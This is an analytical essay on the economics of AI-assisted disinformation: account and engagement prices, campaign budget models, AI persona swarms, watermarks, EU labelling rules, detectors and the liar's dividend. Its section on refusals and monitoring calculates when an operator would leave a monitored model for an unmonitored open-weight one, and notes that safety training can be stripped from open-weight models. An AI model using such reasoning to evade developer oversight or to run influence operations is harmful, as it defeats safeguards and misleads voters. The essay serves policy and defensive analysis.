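A disinformation campaign has to get people to see its falsehoods and believe them, and cheaper writing may help with neither. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). They accepted that generative AI makes false text, pictures and video much cheaper to create, but wrote that getting a falsehood into people's feeds costs far more than creating it and that AI does not reduce that cost.

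Kapoor and Narayanan's example is an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, which caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. It was a poor fake, with fence bars that blurred into each other. They attribute its success to the blue tick that made the posting account look like a news organisation, and to the verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers that repeated it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked just as well, and a digital artist could have made a better fake in ten minutes.

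Reader demand may limit a campaign even more. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that more falsehoods will find more readers only if people want falsehoods they can't already get. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, although it is free and plentiful. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most of it. Better fakes would have little effect on this because reliable content is so much more common. They cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misleading content. Schneier (2025), in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adds that people share things to show which side they are on, so they may not care whether a story is true.

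Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that extra falsehoods have little room to spread because attention is finite, but finite attention alone doesn't guarantee this. If one post in 100 is false and the number of false posts rises tenfold, ten posts in 109 are false, and someone who reads 100 posts at random sees about nine false ones instead of one. The extra volume is harmless only if readers skip most of it or the algorithms that rank their feeds filter most of it out. That is plausible for national politics, where true stories are plentiful, but less plausible for a small-town flood that no reporter has covered.

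The best-known disinformation campaign is the large operation that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, ran on Twitter in 2016. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Kapoor and Narayanan cite similar findings as a sign that people overrate such campaigns. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think the operation shows the limits of human staff, which AI could remove. The findings fit both explanations. Automation would have changed little if hardly anyone outside a partisan minority wanted the content, but it could have changed a lot if the staff were too few to reach and answer other users.

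### Seventy-eight uses of AI in elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan checked their argument against every case in WIRED's worldwide list of AI-made political content from a year of elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and 19 of those seemed meant to improve their material rather than mislead anyone.

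For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Donald Trump shared AI pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but his campaign could have produced similar pictures by handing out free T-shirts at a rally. Two of the pictures he shared showed a real supporter.

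A few hundred dollars per fake adds up over a whole campaign. Operation Overload, which floods newsrooms with fakes, made 587 in eight months. At $300 each they would have cost about $176,000, and at $1 each, $587. A government could pay either sum, but a handful of volunteers could afford only the smaller one. Money is also not the only obstacle. A reader commenting on Schneier's post objects that "cheap" doesn't mean "just as easy", since AI also saves time and lets people without the skill do the work. Hiring an impersonator also creates a witness, though the consultant behind the fake Biden call used AI and still ended up with one.

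The list has other weaknesses as evidence. It contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it would omit fakes that passed as genuine and most AI-written text. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, though they note that another list covering a longer period had only 133 entries. The costs are their own estimates. They also treat scams as a different problem, in which more sophisticated video might well be more convincing. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were scams, which leaves 35 political ones.

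Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI content with cheap fakes, such as a video of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur her words. This comparison doesn't depend on their cost estimates. The News Literacy Project, an American educational charity, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to 1.

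AI's share now seems to be larger, although the newer figures compare it with falsehoods of every kind. *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which collects figures from fact-checkers across Europe, counts 210 articles about AI-made or AI-altered content among 1,361, or one for every 5.5 articles about something else. At Full Fact, the British charity, the ratio is about one to three. The European share was also between 15% and 16% in December 2025, when EDMO (2026) reported a record 252 articles out of 1,605, so it has not kept climbing. EDMO thinks the latest increase probably came from a craze for AI-generated videos of football fans at the World Cup, which has little to do with propaganda.

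### What accounts and attention cost

Researchers now track the prices of fake accounts and fake engagement. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what sellers charge to get a new account through a platform's text-message check. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the results when the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, bought fake engagement for its own harmless posts in late 2025.

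| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of one account, by country | $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $4.93 in Japan | University of Cambridge |
| Verification of one account, by platform | $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X, $0.89 for Telegram, $1.02 for WhatsApp | University of Cambridge |
| One ready-made account | 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X, 8.6 on Facebook | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
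| 156,000 fake views on X | €10 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| 1,000 views of an advertisement placed from a fake account | €0.63 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| One fake comment on an advertisement | 0.7 euro cents | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |

Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". The real cost of a working account is somewhat higher than the list price, because not every purchase works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At 26 cents an attempt with no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second.

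In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence operations raised demand, since these operations need local phone numbers on the two messaging apps. But a 15% rise adds only 15 cents to the price of a WhatsApp account.

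Fake engagement was already cheap before generative AI. *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* reports that NATO StratCom COE paid €300 in 2019 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. In 2025 the centre got 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views for €252. The report on the 2025 purchase also gives €252 as the cost of its advertising test, so one of the two figures may be a mistake, but even several times that amount would be small.

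These prices are evidence against the claim that distribution is the expensive part, if distribution means accounts, likes and views. But buying them doesn't guarantee that anyone will read and believe a post. Fake followers can't vote, so their likes help only if they lead a platform to show the post to real users, which the NATO purchases did not test. Even the advertisements, which the platforms delivered, got just 200 likes from 206,234 views. An audience that listens takes longer to build and has no list price. In the Fish Food operation, a post's views probably depended more on the account that published it than on the text.

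### A month's budget

The share of a campaign's budget spent on content depends on what the operator would have done without AI. Suppose an operator wants 10,000 posts and 20 short videos over four weeks, spread across 500 accounts. Labour costs $5.47 an hour, Musser's midpoint, and a euro is worth $1.15. Accounts cost 10 cents each, and the operator must replace half of them, since platforms removed about half of the fake accounts in the NATO experiment within five weeks. Each account takes 15 minutes of work a week for replies and upkeep. The operator also buys the same engagement as the NATO centre did, and a million advertising views at the price the centre paid.

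The columns below differ in how the operator gets the content:

- **Copying:** staff write 100 posts, paste each one 100 times, and spend an hour finding and recaptioning each video.
- **Original work by hand:** posts cost 36 cents each and videos $200.
- **People using AI:** posts cost 8.1 cents, as in Musser's formula with 2026 model prices. Videos cost $2, including the time spent watching rejected clips.
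- **Software alone:** nobody checks anything, and a small model runs each account for 10 cents a week.

| Item | Copying | Original work by hand | People using AI | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | $36 | $3,600 | $810 | under $1 |
| Videos | $109 | $4,000 | $40 | about $1 |
| Accounts | $75 | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Running the accounts | $2,735 | $2,735 | $2,735 | $200 |
| Fake engagement | $290 | $290 | $290 | $290 |
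| Advertising views | $725 | $725 | $725 | $725 |
| Total | $3,970 | $11,425 | $4,675 | about $1,290 |
| Content's share | 4% | 67% | 18% | under 1% |

On these assumptions, Kapoor and Narayanan are right about an operator who copies existing posts but wrong about one who wants original material. The operator who wants original material spends two-thirds of the budget on content without AI, and using AI cuts the total by 59%. Switching to AI would raise the copying operator's total costs by 18%, so that operator would switch only to get posts that are harder to recognise as copies or better suited to the audience.

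Content's share of the budget depends a lot on the assumed price of advertising. The views the NATO centre bought were very cheap, and voters in a contested election would probably cost more to reach. If views cost ten times as much, content would take up 42% of the budget if made by hand and 8% if made with AI.

Campaigns that buy attention on a large scale spend far more on distribution than on production. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks US political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million in the 2026 midterm campaign, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. That is about $620,000 per advertisement, presumably most of it for showing them. If each had cost $50,000 to make without AI, production would have come to $11 million, or 8% of the total.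 Many of these advertisements may not have been meant to deceive, but the campaigns evidently didn't need a large saving to start using AI.

### Software that runs the accounts

For an operator who already writes with AI, the largest remaining cost in the budget is the labour of running accounts. Handing that work to software saves $2,535, three times as much as dropping human review of the content. The claim that AI doesn't reduce distribution costs therefore holds only if software can't do this work. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* similarly argues that disinformation has been easy to generate for some time and that changes in distribution are a growing concern.

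In a March 2023 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that the cost of producing lies doesn't limit influence operations, but they named personalised conversation as probably the biggest threat from language models. Simon, Altay and Mercier set that possibility aside the same year as entirely speculative. It is less speculative now that chatbots have changed people's opinions about immigration in experiments and one has won more trust than human texters did over a week of messages.

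Conversation is also where AI cuts costs the most. Paying workers $5.47 an hour to chat for 15 minutes with each of a million people costs about $1.4 million. If a small model reads 3,000 tokens before each of 50 replies in each chat, at 10 cents per million tokens, the same million chats cost about $15,000. But the people in the experiments had already agreed to talk, whereas a campaign has to get strangers to answer first.

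Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect that a single adversary could run thousands of fake personas, test huge numbers of message variants and make a fringe opinion look like a majority view. They say the resulting harms would depend on how platforms and governments respond.

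Much less of this has happened in real campaigns. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write that there is "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They sort AI-supported campaigns into four levels, and the table pairs each level with the evidence.

| Level | What the software does | Evidence |
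|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages for human operators | Many real campaigns, including DC Weekly |
| Coordinated personas | Maintains many distinct identities, largely under human direction | A network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI for automated conversations probably belongs here |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Simulations |
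| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | None; a projection |

Software can already do the routine publishing. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts, made matching pictures and videos, and published them through fake accounts on all the platforms they tested. After set-up, nobody had to intervene. The system followed stored instructions and didn't adapt to readers, so it was not a swarm.

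The same report includes an analysis of 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, did the analysis and judged 22% of the profiles to be fake. It found that newer fake accounts increasingly comment under posts by journalists and influencers instead of posting on their own pages. If so, operators can reach an existing audience without building their own, which would weaken the argument about distribution. But Cyabra has a commercial interest in the threat, and its analysis does not establish how many readers the comments convinced or how much human work went into them.

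Coordination may need little management. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, 2025) placed ten AI operators in a simulated social network with 40 AI users and told the operators to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version the operators knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to propose and rank strategies. Operators that knew their teammates but held no meetings coordinated nearly as much as those that met. The operators repeated each other's posts and settled on similar messages without human guidance.

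A human manager would therefore have less to do, but the simulation can't show whether the campaign would work. The "users" who adopted the hashtag were language models with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and their network of 50 had no moderators to ban anyone. Anthropic's simulated campaigns included bans and posting limits, but their audience was also simulated.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, particularly in the African countries they study. People supply established accounts, local knowledge and a trusted reputation, while the software supplies volume and translation. Models still perform worse in many African languages than in English. This makes a convincing local persona harder to automate, but it also weakens automated moderation. Only 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, and radio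 remains the most widely used source of news. A campaign might still reach listeners through the journalists and politicians who are online. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also caution that experiments with cheap AI-written posts don't establish the cost of a complete campaign.

One kind of campaign may not be limited by human attention. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think its main target is the software that collects text for training language models. This software can process far more text than any person can read, so publishing more could directly increase a campaign's reach. Voters consult the resulting models, and in a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot.

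There is some evidence that propaganda can influence language models through their training data. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waight and others, which found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such material can make open-weight models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. The study concerns slanted coverage rather than invented events, and developers can filter the data they collect. But a propagandist who writes for machines doesn't need accounts, followers or readers who want to believe the story, so the cost of each additional article matters a great deal.

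## What can raise the cost again?

Developers, platforms and governments can make fabrication more expensive in several ways, most of which change a term in the cost formulas. A model that refuses requests has a lower usable rate, so a reviewer reads more outputs for each one worth posting. A developer that watches for misuse and closes accounts adds an expected penalty to every output. Labels and checks reduce the chance that a fabrication convinces anyone, but don't change the cost of making it. How much these measures cost an operator depends on the operator's alternatives.

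### Refusals, monitoring and the next-best option

At Musser's midpoints, a team whose model produces usable posts 75% of the time pays 9.4 cents per usable post. Refusals that cut the usable rate to 50% raise the cost to 14 cents. Writing by hand becomes cheaper only when fewer than about 19% of the outputs are usable.

To model monitoring, Musser supposes that a developer detects misuse with probability λ for each output and blocks the account. The operator then pays a penalty P, which is the working time it takes to open a new account and resume. Each output therefore carries an average extra cost of Pλ, and

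cost of a post = (w / (αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

Musser sets P, the cost to the operator of each detection, at between half an hour's and two hours' wages, or $6.84 at the midpoint, and concedes that this may be generous. At that midpoint, detecting one output in 1,000 adds about 0.7 cents to the cost of each output.

Monitoring can deter an operator from using a model even if it detects few outputs, provided the operator's only alternative is to pay writers. In Musser's simulation, if 75% of a model's outputs are usable, detecting 4% of outputs removes the reason to use it (95% interval 0.9% to 12%). Using only the midpoints of the input ranges gives 3%.

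Now suppose the operator can also download an open-weight model, which nobody monitors, with a usable rate of 0.70. Its posts cost 10.1 cents, only 0.7 cents more than posts from the monitored model. The operator switches when

Pλ = (w / (αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

where p₁ is the usable rate of the monitored model and p₂ that of the open-weight one. The right-hand side is 7.1 cents × 0.05/0.70, or about half a cent per output. Dividing by $6.84 gives a detection rate of 0.074%, or one output in 1,350. An operator who needs 10 million usable posts generates 13.3 million outputs, so at that rate the developer would catch them about 9,900 times, at a total cost of about $67,000.

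| Operator's alternative | Detection rate at which they switch | Most that monitoring can add over 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | About 3% | $2.7 million |
| Open-weight model, 70% usable | About 0.07% | $67,000 |
| Open-weight model, 75% usable or better | They never use the monitored model | Nothing |

The $67,000 is the difference in cost between the two models, so a larger penalty doesn't raise it. If the developer made new accounts harder to open, the operator would leave at a lower detection rate but wouldn't lose any more money.

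Musser's figures for this limit conflict. The sensitivity analysis gives $740,000 for this case, with an interval from $44,000 to $3.0 million. An earlier passage puts the added cost at under $250,000 when the open-weight model performs 90% as well as the monitored one, but that gap is wider and should allow a higher cost. Averaging the formula over Musser's full ranges, instead of using the midpoints, gives about $96,000 for usable rates of 0.75 and 0.70. The most expensive combination in those ranges gives only $930,000, so the published formula and inputs can't produce an interval that reaches $3.0 million. They are consistent with the $250,000 figure. The $740,000 figure is probably an error, or belongs to a different pair of usable rates.

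Monitoring can add proportionally more to the cost of a small campaign, because switching to an open-weight model may involve a set-up cost. If that cost is $600, Musser's price for fine-tuning, an operator who wants only 10,000 posts would switch only once the detection rate exceeded about 0.7%. Monitoring could then add as much as $667 to a bill of $944. A company that hosts open-weight models would spare the operator most of the set-up cost, though it could also do some monitoring.

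The formula may also understate the value of monitoring, since P covers only working time. When OpenAI catches an operation, it may publish an account of it. If exposure would cost the operator $10,000 in lost accounts and fresh preparation, the operator would have reason to leave the monitored model even at a detection rate of one in two million. Yet many operators still use ChatGPT. Musser suggests that propagandists may settle for tools that are easy to use rather than the cheapest ones, and notes that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. A ban or a string of refusals might persuade such an operator to give up on language models, which would be worth far more than $67,000.

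### How well do open-weight models fill the gap?

For short propaganda posts, open-weight models are now as useful as monitored proprietary models, or more useful. In tests by Quelle and colleagues, the open-weight Ministral 14B promoted the state-linked claim in 91% of its responses, far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. In Musser's model, an operator would choose Ministral over these models regardless of their detection rates, so stricter monitoring of ChatGPT or Claude would not raise the operator's cost.

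The existing refusals still have some value. They cost an operator who now uses Ministral roughly 0.7 cents a post, or $70,000 over 10 million posts. That is about what the operator would save by switching to a commercial model that complied every time and produced only usable posts.

Safeguards are worth more on tasks where the best commercial models are well ahead of open-weight ones. Suppose a commercial model could run a campaign with nobody checking its posts, while the open-weight model still needed a reviewer. If the commercial model refused, the operator would have to keep paying the reviewer, at about 6.7 cents a post, or $670,000 over 10 million posts. Anthropic's simulated campaigns suggest its models may be close to working without a reviewer, but the published scores don't include an open-weight model, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap would also shrink as open-weight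 models improved.

Developers can train open-weight models to refuse too, but other people can remove that training, as they had for two of the models in the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests.

Free tools have also become good enough for some video. A team at Utah Valley University made deepfakes over one weekend, using open-source and low-cost software on an old student laptop (TechBuzz News, 2026). The team filmed two researchers reading the same script, then replaced one researcher's face and voice with the other's. *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026) reports that in the resulting experiment, 58.7% of participants who saw synthetic videos thought they were real. The participants presumably didn't know the researchers, so a deepfake of a familiar politician might fool fewer people. Some of the software may also have been a commercial service whose owner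 could refuse or monitor requests.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark makes an output less valuable but no more expensive to produce, so Musser's formula has no term for it. The formula for forged documents accounts for watermarks better, because a watermark that somebody looks for lowers a forgery's chance of passing every check.

C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed metadata to a file, recording which tool made it and how people edited it. Google DeepMind's SynthID places an invisible watermark in the content itself. As OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains, the metadata holds more information, but it often gets lost when people upload, resize or screenshot a file. The watermark survives more of these changes. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, and in October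 it announced an extension to text in the EU.

OpenAI also runs a public tool that looks for both signals. In October 2026 a fact-checker used it on a video of a police officer freeing a trapped bear cub. The tool found a SynthID mark, which confirmed that the video was AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026). If the tool finds no signal, OpenAI draws no conclusion, since the file may have lost its marks or come from another company's model.

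Text is the latest medium to be watermarked. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. InfoQ (2026) reports that it is applied as the model picks each word and covers both the chat website and developers' use of the model. The watermark carries no information about the user, so it could help a platform recognise Claude's writing but wouldn't help investigators identify the operator. The EU code behind these changes exempts "very short text", which probably includes the 40-token social media posts in Musser's model.

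A mark is also little help to readers unless the platform shows it to them. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator's March 2026 audit, covers more than 200 images and videos that a journalist made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted on five platforms that had promised to label such content.

| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled | Cost of an unlabelled post, compared with no labelling |
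|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 3 times |
| YouTube | About 50% | 2 times |
| TikTok | About a third | 1.5 times |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 1.2 times |

The last column assumes that a labelled post is worthless to the operator and that posts are labelled at random. The second assumption is false, because whether a post was labelled depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload. This is partly because platforms look for different signals. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* notes that Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them, because those three didn't read the metadata field that Meta uses. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025.

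These multipliers apply only to people who use the large companies' tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that the makers of many other image generators have little incentive to mark their output. As with monitoring, a watermark can therefore raise an operator's cost by at most the cost of switching to a tool without one.

### The EU's labelling duty

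Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. A voluntary code from June sets out practical steps, and its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

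Companies that supply AI systems have a separate duty to mark the systems' output so that software can recognise it. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Breaking the transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Content published before the rules took effect doesn't need a label.

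The duty will probably have most effect on advertisers, ordinary publishers and the suppliers of popular tools, because regulators can identify and fine them. A covert operator already hides who is behind the content and is unlikely to disclose how it was made. Fines also do little to deter an anonymous operator in a country that won't enforce them.

Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026) describes the duty as covering content that has not undergone human review or editorial control. A false news site that employs an editor, as many of the better-run ones would, might therefore try to claim an exemption. The law would then put more pressure on the sloppiest sites, which are also the easiest to recognise.

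### Detectors and their false alarms

Software that detects AI content without relying on a watermark doesn't need the model developer's cooperation, so it can also detect output from open-weight models. Its value depends on how often it raises false alarms and how rare fabrications are.

The best text detectors now do very well on long documents. At the error rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, a platform that received a million long documents, 10,000 of them AI-generated, would catch 9,700 of those and wrongly flag about 100 others.

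Voice detection is less reliable. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls, of which 100 use a fake voice, and the detector has the same error rate for real and fake voices. It would catch about 95 fakes and flag about 5,500 genuine customers. If a clerk on $20 an hour spent five minutes on each flagged call, the bank would pay roughly $9,300, or $98 for each fake it caught. That is cheap if each fraud would have cost thousands of dollars, but the 5,500 customers would have to prove who they are.

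A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish missed fakes from false alarms. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) notes that accuracy usually gives every kind of error equal weight, though in court the consequences of errors vary. A missed fake could lead to an innocent person's conviction, while a false alarm could discredit a genuine recording of a crime.

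Companies' own detectors seem patchy. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of those. Even a perfect detector would show only that AI made something, which is a weak sign of deception now that so many honest people write with AI. Platforms that removed everything AI-written would mostly remove harmless text.

Readers can make a simpler check by looking at who posted the item. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied reactions to an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, that an Israeli news presenter shared in March 2024. Among the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. The most common theme, at 37%, was the source's reputation and suspected motives, while only 10.3% concerned the use of AI. Popular comments aren't a fair sample of readers, and people who judge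 by the source may also reject a genuine recording from someone they dislike. But improving the quality of a fake would do little to persuade readers who distrust its source.

### What checking and warnings cost honest people

Honest people do most of the work of verification. Journalists and open-source investigators told Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, that AI manipulation, shrinking access to footage and rising costs were making their work harder. They now have to consider small alterations to real photographs as well as wholly invented photographs.

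Watermarks may help fact-checkers more than they hurt propagandists. Suppose a fact-checker on $30 an hour needs three hours ($90) to check a suspicious video by ordinary means, but five minutes ($2.50) if it carries a watermark. If 60% of the AI videos that reach the fact-checker are watermarked, the average cost falls from $90 to $38.50, including five minutes spent looking for a watermark on each of the others. The savings come from pranks and engagement bait, even though serious campaigns avoid tools that add watermarks, and they leave the fact-checker more time for the remaining videos.

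Warning the public is cheaper than checking, but it can make people doubt true news. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this on 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some participants watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, others watched one about making art, and a control group watched neither. All of them then judged whether the events in eight news items, four true and four AI-made fakes, had happened.

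The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item fake by 16%, enough to move someone from a 50% chance to about 54%. The effect did not appear to be confined to the fakes, and participants became no better at telling true from false. Every group performed barely above chance.

A small rise in general doubt does more damage when most news is true. If 95 items in 100 are true and readers become four percentage points more likely to reject each one, they reject about four more true items and 0.2 more false ones. The evidence for the effect is modest, since a separate measure of participants' bias towards answering "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. The video gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so teaching that includes such advice might work better. Awareness alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. In the Utah experiment, people who called themselves extremely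 familiar with deepfakes correctly identified whether they had seen one 41% of the time, compared with 42% for those who were not at all familiar.

### Denying real evidence

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the way public awareness of deepfakes helps dishonest people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. A false denial takes one sentence, and no safeguard on an AI model can make it harder to make.

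*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) tested such denials on 182 people in Germany in early 2024. Each participant saw a real video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

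| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, politician A | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, politician B | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, politician A | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, politician B | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Politicians fared clearly better when they lied than when they apologised. But an apology admits the offence, so part of the gap may be a penalty for confessing, and the study had no group in which the politician stayed silent for comparison. Only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings came from participants believing that the video was manipulated. The participants were mostly students and knew little about either politician beforehand, which probably made the lie easier to accept.

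Schiff and colleagues got a different result for video when they compared false claims with silence. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* summarises their experiments on Americans who learned of real scandals involving politicians. When people read about the scandal, a false claim of misinformation cut the share who opposed the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, to between 32% and 34%. When they saw it on video, the claim made no significant difference, although the latest experiment suggested that this could change as awareness of deepfakes grows. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half of those videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, which may have made the viewers harder to persuade that the footage was fake. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media in either set of experiments.

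In court, a denial can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the audio. Prosecutors may then have to find the original file, call witnesses or hire experts. If that takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, the denial costs them $10,000.

Vague denials are even harder to check. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery of the unrest but didn't identify the images. Some of the imagery may well have been fake, but journalists couldn't test the claim without knowing which images he meant, and it cast doubt on genuine footage too.

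Signing real recordings at the moment of capture would protect them from such denials, but it would make unsigned recordings less credible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, as far as the public can tell, that a genuine unsigned recording is fake. Suppose 90 of 100 damaging recordings are genuine and 10 are fake. If none is signed, the public has reason to put that probability at 10%. If 72 of the genuine ones carry signatures that nobody can forge, 28 unsigned recordings remain, 10 of them fake, and the probability rises to 36%. A politician filmed by a witness whose old phone can't sign recordings could then deny the footage more easily than before.

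## How have forecasts based on falling costs fared, and how should a threat model use the cost?

Forecasters have warned since 2019 that cheaper text, and later cheaper images and video, would fill public debate with lies. Most were right that costs would fall and that propagandists would adopt the new tools, though this sometimes took years longer than they expected. The evidence for the harm they predicted is much weaker. Some sceptics were wrong too, mainly in underestimating how far AI would spread into politics.

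### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user began, but released only a small version. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the possible misuses, and argued that such technology was making disinformation campaigns cheaper. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

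OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. If all of those samples were usable, Musser's midpoints give a cost of 14 cents a post, compared with 36 cents for a post written by hand. But "reasonable" meant only that the text was coherent, and a propagandist also needs it to make a particular claim. If one coherent sample in ten did so, only 5% of all samples were usable and a post cost $1.42. The forecast therefore probably failed at its first step, because GPT-2 didn't make useful propaganda cheaper. It looks better over a longer period, since by September 2023 DC Weekly was publishing articles rewritten by GPT-3, the next model in the series.

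In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted its parameters online. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that June to warn about spam, fraud and harassment. This time costs did fall, because an operator with a suitable computer no longer needed a developer's permission. Traces of a Llama 3 model in Storm-1516's articles suggest that some propagandists used open-weight models. But Meta chose to release its later models openly, so the leak itself may have made little difference by then. Nobody has measured the harm from open-weight models separately.

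### The deluge expected in 2024

As the cost of making fakes fell, commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge" before the 2024 elections. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the similarly titled study of DC Weekly, found that deceptive fakes were rare compared with other political uses of AI in Taiwan and India. In the United States, the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact concluded in 2024 that the expected avalanche of AI misinformation had not arrived. Of the 78 cases that Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed, the 39 deceptive ones would have been cheap to make even without AI.

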